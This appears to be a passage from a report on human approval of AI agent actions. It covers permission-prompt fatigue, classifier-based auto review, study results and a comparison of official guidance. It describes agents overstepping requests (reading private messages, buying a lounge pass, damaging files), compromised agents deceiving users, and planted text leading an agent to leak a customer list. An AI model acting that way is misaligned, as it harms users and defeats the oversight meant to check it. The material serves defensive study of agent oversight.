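Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in this study were unsafe, and employees who rarely see an attack would probably be less suspicious than the participants were.

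Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that tracks where files come from and supplies the facts for the prompt. When they let it block actions itself, unsafe actions took effect in 5.0% of cases for one agent, down from 43.3%, though the agent completed slightly less harmless work. A vendor whose software can show a person why an action is dangerous should also consider letting it block the action.

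Approval prompts often omit the effect of an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people with compromised agents and found that many failed to notice the deception. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user's work and are easy to verify. In the invoice example, a link to the step that copied the full invoices would let the user check the claim in seconds.

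### Why people stop reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research company replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, and the commands they approved were never run. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

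Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, with 110 still getting through. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own systems might do better, though they would also face more prompts over a working day.

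Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people did not review prompts more carefully when there were fewer of them. In the study, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. There was no attacker, but seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a model decided when to ask. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

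| | Approve every action | A model decides when to ask | The user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but blocked less. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until a prompt appeared, and then they usually approved. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts. Some people also joined the rule-writing group without random assignment. Even so, the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, and that a firm also needs some rules that nobody can waive in the moment.

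### Choosing which actions need approval

People have limited attention, so human approval is best used for actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone outside the firm. A mistaken draft does little harm compared with a customer list sent to a stranger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found in interviews and a survey that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

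Some evidence suggests that people do examine larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

At the furniture firm, the agent could read the price list and save drafts without approval. Software could block any message that would send one customer's prices to another. Price changes, deletions and messages to new addresses would need the salesperson's approval. For a new address, the approval prompt should show whose data the message contains and that the address came from a public form. As the auditor example shows, a prompt that appears only at the last step must also explain the earlier steps.

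A firm that lets an agent read data without approval should still limit which records the agent can open. The Copilot and Agentforce attacks show that reading private data can do harm even when it doesn't change any records.

Automated review still leaves some decisions to people. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so the user reviews the cases that the classifier flagged as most suspicious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

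### What the guidance asks for

OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and the six agencies disagree about how often an agent should ask for human approval. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* is a guide for developers who use its agent-building tool, and OpenAI now lists the guide under legacy products.

| | OpenAI's guide | Frontier Model Forum | Six cyber agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that need approval | Every operation through an MCP tool, including reads | High-stakes or irreversible actions | High-impact actions, and those where errors are costly, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network |
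| Suitable tasks | Any, with caution about access | Deployers weigh usefulness against security | Only low-risk tasks without sensitive data |
| Status | A company's advice | Industry advice | Government advice |

OpenAI's rule lets the user stop any tool call, but an agent that makes a hundred calls would produce a hundred prompts. Anthropic's experiment suggests that few people would still be reading the prompts by the hundredth. Codex now has its own automatic review mode. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight", but it doesn't say how to detect this.

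The agencies' limit on suitable tasks is much stricter than current practice. Taken literally, it would stop the furniture firm from connecting its sales agent to customers' contracts and prices. The agencies also want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. When the stakes are moderate, they suggest approval by several agents, so an automatic reviewer could still fit their advice. When the stakes are high, they want a person to approve as well.

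The Frontier Model Forum gives users some of the responsibility, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Desktop Extensions, while the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address their practices to developers, vendors and operators. The agencies' approach is more realistic for a business, because an employee who clicks "approve" can't inspect the vendor's filters or change the agent's permissions.

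OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Firms can check their designs against it, but it has no legal force. The six agencies list it as a resource and recommend OWASP's work for planning against threats. *Radio With No Radar* reports that a separate OWASP list for agents' add-on skills covers the gateway problem as a capability inside another company's platform that no outside scanner can reach.

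None of these documents legally binds the furniture firm. In practice, the strictest rules it faces are those the vendor's software enforces, such as Salesforce's block on showing links to unlisted addresses. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a standard for agents in government, which includes defining who is responsible for what and putting guardrails on inputs, tools and outputs.

Much of the work at NIST, the US standards agency, is still preparatory. In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting for agents. NIST has also proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and their remedies,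 open for comment until 18 December. NIST's newer documents use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to do so.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring, keeping evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The document's definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If text planted in a lead made the sales agent email out the customer list, that definition would not cover the theft.
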